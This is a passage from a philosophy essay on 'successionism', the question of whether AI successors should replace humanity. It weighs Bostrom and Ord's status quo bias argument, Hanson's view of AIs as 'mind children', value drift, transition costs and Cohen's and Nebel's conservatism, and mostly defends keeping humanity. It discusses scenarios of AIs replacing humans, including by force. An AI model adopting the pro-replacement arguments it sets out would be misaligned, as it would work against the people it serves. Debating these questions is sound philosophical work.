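People can also argue from history, without measurements, that the goal favours the status quo. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of ours from millions of years ago, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry, music or medicine, and might well have voted no. We are glad that the choice was not left to them, and our successors may one day be glad that it was not left to us.

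However, almost any successor would be glad to have taken over. An AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips would be glad, if it could feel gladness, that humans had not stopped it. The tribe were also deciding whether to enhance themselves, so their own descendants would have had the poetry. They would have had much less reason to make way for cleverer apes who were not their descendants.

More recent ancestors would have disapproved of us too. A twelfth-century abbot who saw modern Paris would be appalled by the divorces, the atheism and the Sunday shopping, and we think he would be wrong about at least some of this. But he would be right to be appalled by a Paris with nobody in it. His mistakes about how people should live are a reason to be modest about our own opinions on that subject, but they give us very little reason to doubt that there should be people.

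Robin Hanson, who imagined the economy of emulations, thinks it is a mistake to fear strange descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that hesitation and fear have held back nuclear energy and genetic engineering and deprived us of flying cars. He wants people to let their artificial descendants choose what they become. In a passage reproduced in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he says that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens. He argues that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones, so an instinct to fight AIs would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

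The post that reproduces this passage accuses Hanson of missing a basic distinction. The distinction that matters most here is between genes and culture. A gene that led people to build machines instead of having children would soon disappear, however much human culture the machines inherited. AI may help ideas spread, but the spread of an idea need not be good for the people who hold it. People also don't have to want what evolution rewards. Bostrom and Ord point out that it may have rewarded rape, plunder and cheating, and millions of people use contraception without feeling obliged to spread their genes.

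### Drifting without AI

On his blog, Hanson asks readers to imagine that people permanently prevent any AIs that might take control. That future would still be strange to us, because our descendants would keep changing their minds about religion, family and politics. If we object to AIs because they wouldn't share our values, it seems we should object to our distant descendants too.

Bentham's Bulldog turns this into a dilemma, arguing that over long periods values either stay roughly the same or drift. They would stay the same only if some power locked them in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced every later society to think as they did. Otherwise, the values that last will tend to be those that spread most efficiently, whether or not they are good. On this view, the far future will be alien with or without AI, so its strangeness is not a particular reason to object to AIs governing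 it.

One could try to escape the dilemma by locking in only the most important values. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the same dilemma applies to those values, and that preserving anything as intended for millions of years would be very difficult. This is a strong argument against wanting the future to agree with the present.

But even if values are certain to change, some changes could be larger or worse than others. Suppose that in ten thousand years humans left to themselves would still share 20 per cent of what we care about, and AIs would share 2 per cent. Both would seem alien, but the humans would have kept ten times as much. The figures could be the other way round, since reflective AIs might stay closer to our considered values than humans whose values had become common only because they spread well. Nobody knows which would stay closer, and the inevitability of drift doesn't help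 to decide.

On the pro-human view, it also matters more who changes values than whether they are preserved. Most English speakers today cannot understand Old English, but nobody took the language from its speakers. They and their descendants changed it by using it. Similarly, humans who argue their way to values we would dislike are taking part in the future. But if most change came from blind competition between ideas, people would have much less control over it than they thought. Pro-human people therefore have their own reason to want better ways for humanity to reflect, and AI advisers might help with that without making the decisions.

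### What the move would cost

The charge of bias fails if keeping the present state has real advantages over changing it, even to something better. Bostrom and Ord allow that avoiding the costs of transition can be such an advantage. Few people doubt that metric units are better than American ones, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch, because switching would be so expensive.

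If AIs replaced humanity by force, billions of people would die. A gentler replacement would still leave many people without the children they wanted, and the last generations with nobody to carry on their work. But these losses would happen only once, whereas the benefits of a better civilisation might last indefinitely. If the transition destroyed as much value as a hundred years of everything good in human life, and the successors' lives were 1 per cent better every year afterwards, the gains would make up for the loss in 10,000 years. Successionists often think in millions of years, so someone who simply adds up gains and losses can't refute them by pointing to the harm of the transition alone.

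Risk is a better reason to favour the status quo, but Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpectedly good results, so it supports staying put only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. Cleverer people might also protect us from other dangers, such as pandemics, and a successionist can say the same of AIs. That is a reason to want AI's help, but AIs could protect us without replacing us. The fact that nobody could undo a replacement is also a strong reason to learn more before risking one.

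Bostrom and Ord deliberately leave out duties that do not depend on consequences, such as promises. A couple may have borrowed for thirty years to buy a family home, and a government may have promised pensions to people now at work. People who already exist can hold such claims, unlike people not yet created, so someone who honours these claims will often favour the present arrangement. She does so because she thinks she owes something to particular people, not because she has misjudged which outcome is best.

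This reason applies to whoever is already here, not only to humans. If AIs had run the world for centuries, with plans and promises of their own, and humans proposed to replace them with something cleverer, the AIs' claims would count against replacing them just as ours do now.

But it doesn't protect everything they have. Slave owners made plans that depended on keeping their slaves, and they had no right to the slaves or to the plans. Humans would likewise have no claim to permanent command over conscious AIs. Claims also lapse. We have promised nothing to anyone who will be born in 2400, so our promises can't explain why it matters that anyone is born then. Each new generation acquires its own claims, but only if it comes into existence.

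### Cohen on keeping what is valuable

A reason to keep humanity would last longer if it did not depend on anyone's claims. The philosopher Cohen (2011) offers such a reason in *Rescuing conservatism*. He was a Marxist, and his conservatism is about valuable things, not about property or tradition as such. He describes it as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it.

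Cohen supports this bias with three considerations:

- **Particular valuing:** we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount or kind of value in it.
- **Personal valuing:** we can value a thing because of its special relation to us.
- **Accepting the given:** we should take some things as they are and not try to change everything.

Personal valuing is close to the loyalty to our own kind that Williams defends, but particular valuing could persuade someone with no such loyalty. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of somebody who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person has treated the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", caring about how much beauty there was and not about the statue itself.

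The same complaint applies to a successionist who would give up humanity for a somewhat happier civilisation, because he treats humanity as a container for good lives, to be replaced whenever a better one is available. If Cohen is right, even an alien would have a reason to object.

Nebel shares the intuition but finds several problems with Cohen's explanation of it. A pleasant sensation is valuable for its own sake, but we have no reason to prolong it when we could have a more pleasant one. A sandcastle may be beautiful, but nobody has a reason to preserve it for ever. A successionist could say that humanity is more like a sandcastle than a statue, and has lasted long enough. But people who build a sandcastle expect the tide to destroy it. Humanity has no agreed ending, so stopping it would be more like interrupting a song than letting one finish.

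Restoration raises a more serious problem for the pro-human view. Nebel imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college, turns into a Christian rock label and could still change back. Cohen's principle gives some reason to preserve the label, if it has any value of its own, and no reason to bring back the college. Similarly, if AIs had replaced humanity last year, and humanity could be restored from frozen embryos only by dismantling the AIs, Cohen's principle would favour keeping the AIs. Conservatism would therefore support the successionists' outcome soon after they had brought it about.

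Nebel instead proposes preserving valuable things because their survival is good *for them*. A person is better off living longer, but many philosophers hold that nobody is better off for having come into existence than if they had never existed. On this view, people who die early lose a great deal, while AIs that nobody builds lose nothing. This explains why existing things matter specially without relying on a mere preference for the present. It can also support restoring something we have lost, if coming back would be good for it.

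Nebel's principle works very well for living people. Its implications are less clear if humanity dwindles peacefully and nobody dies early, because it then applies only if humanity has a good of its own, apart from the good of each person. Nebel thinks that ending a friendship can be bad for the friendship, and destroying a sculpture bad for the sculpture, so he could say the same of humanity. Others will find it hard to see how anything could be bad for humanity without being bad for any human.

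### A bias or a value

Cohen uses the word "bias", but his attitude differs from the one in the experiments. Status quo bias makes people keep things, such as unreliable electricity, regardless of their value, whereas Cohen's principle covers only valuable things. It gives nobody a reason to keep malaria, war or dementia, however well established they are. Defenders of humanity could test themselves by asking whether they are as reluctant to lose human diseases and cruelty as to lose friendship and music. If they are, they are probably just attached to the familiar.

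A follower of Cohen can also admit that the new statue would be more beautiful and still want to keep the old one. In Bostrom and Ord's terms, she hasn't wrongly judged one option better because it is the present one. They might reply that ethics requires sound judgements, not a report of what we are fond of. But Cohen claims to have found a reason that a sound judgement should include, and calling it a bias doesn't refute him. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) goes further and proposes that certain properties of a thing directly justify conserving it, which is supposed to avoid status quo bias altogether. The preference for keeping valuable things is probably best seen as a value, though people can easily use it to excuse a bias.

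It isn't clear how much weight this bias towards existing things should carry. Harry, in *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say. A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* stresses that the bias is not absolute. Suppose that a thing counts for 50 per cent more than its value alone because it already exists. Humanity would then be worth keeping if its successors were 40 per cent better, but not if they were twice as good, and Shiller expects them to be very much better than us. Cohen's argument could therefore defeat Shiller's only if keeping humanity counted for far more. But if there is room for both civilisations, humanity doesn't have to be destroyed to make way for its successors, and even a small reason to keep it is enough.
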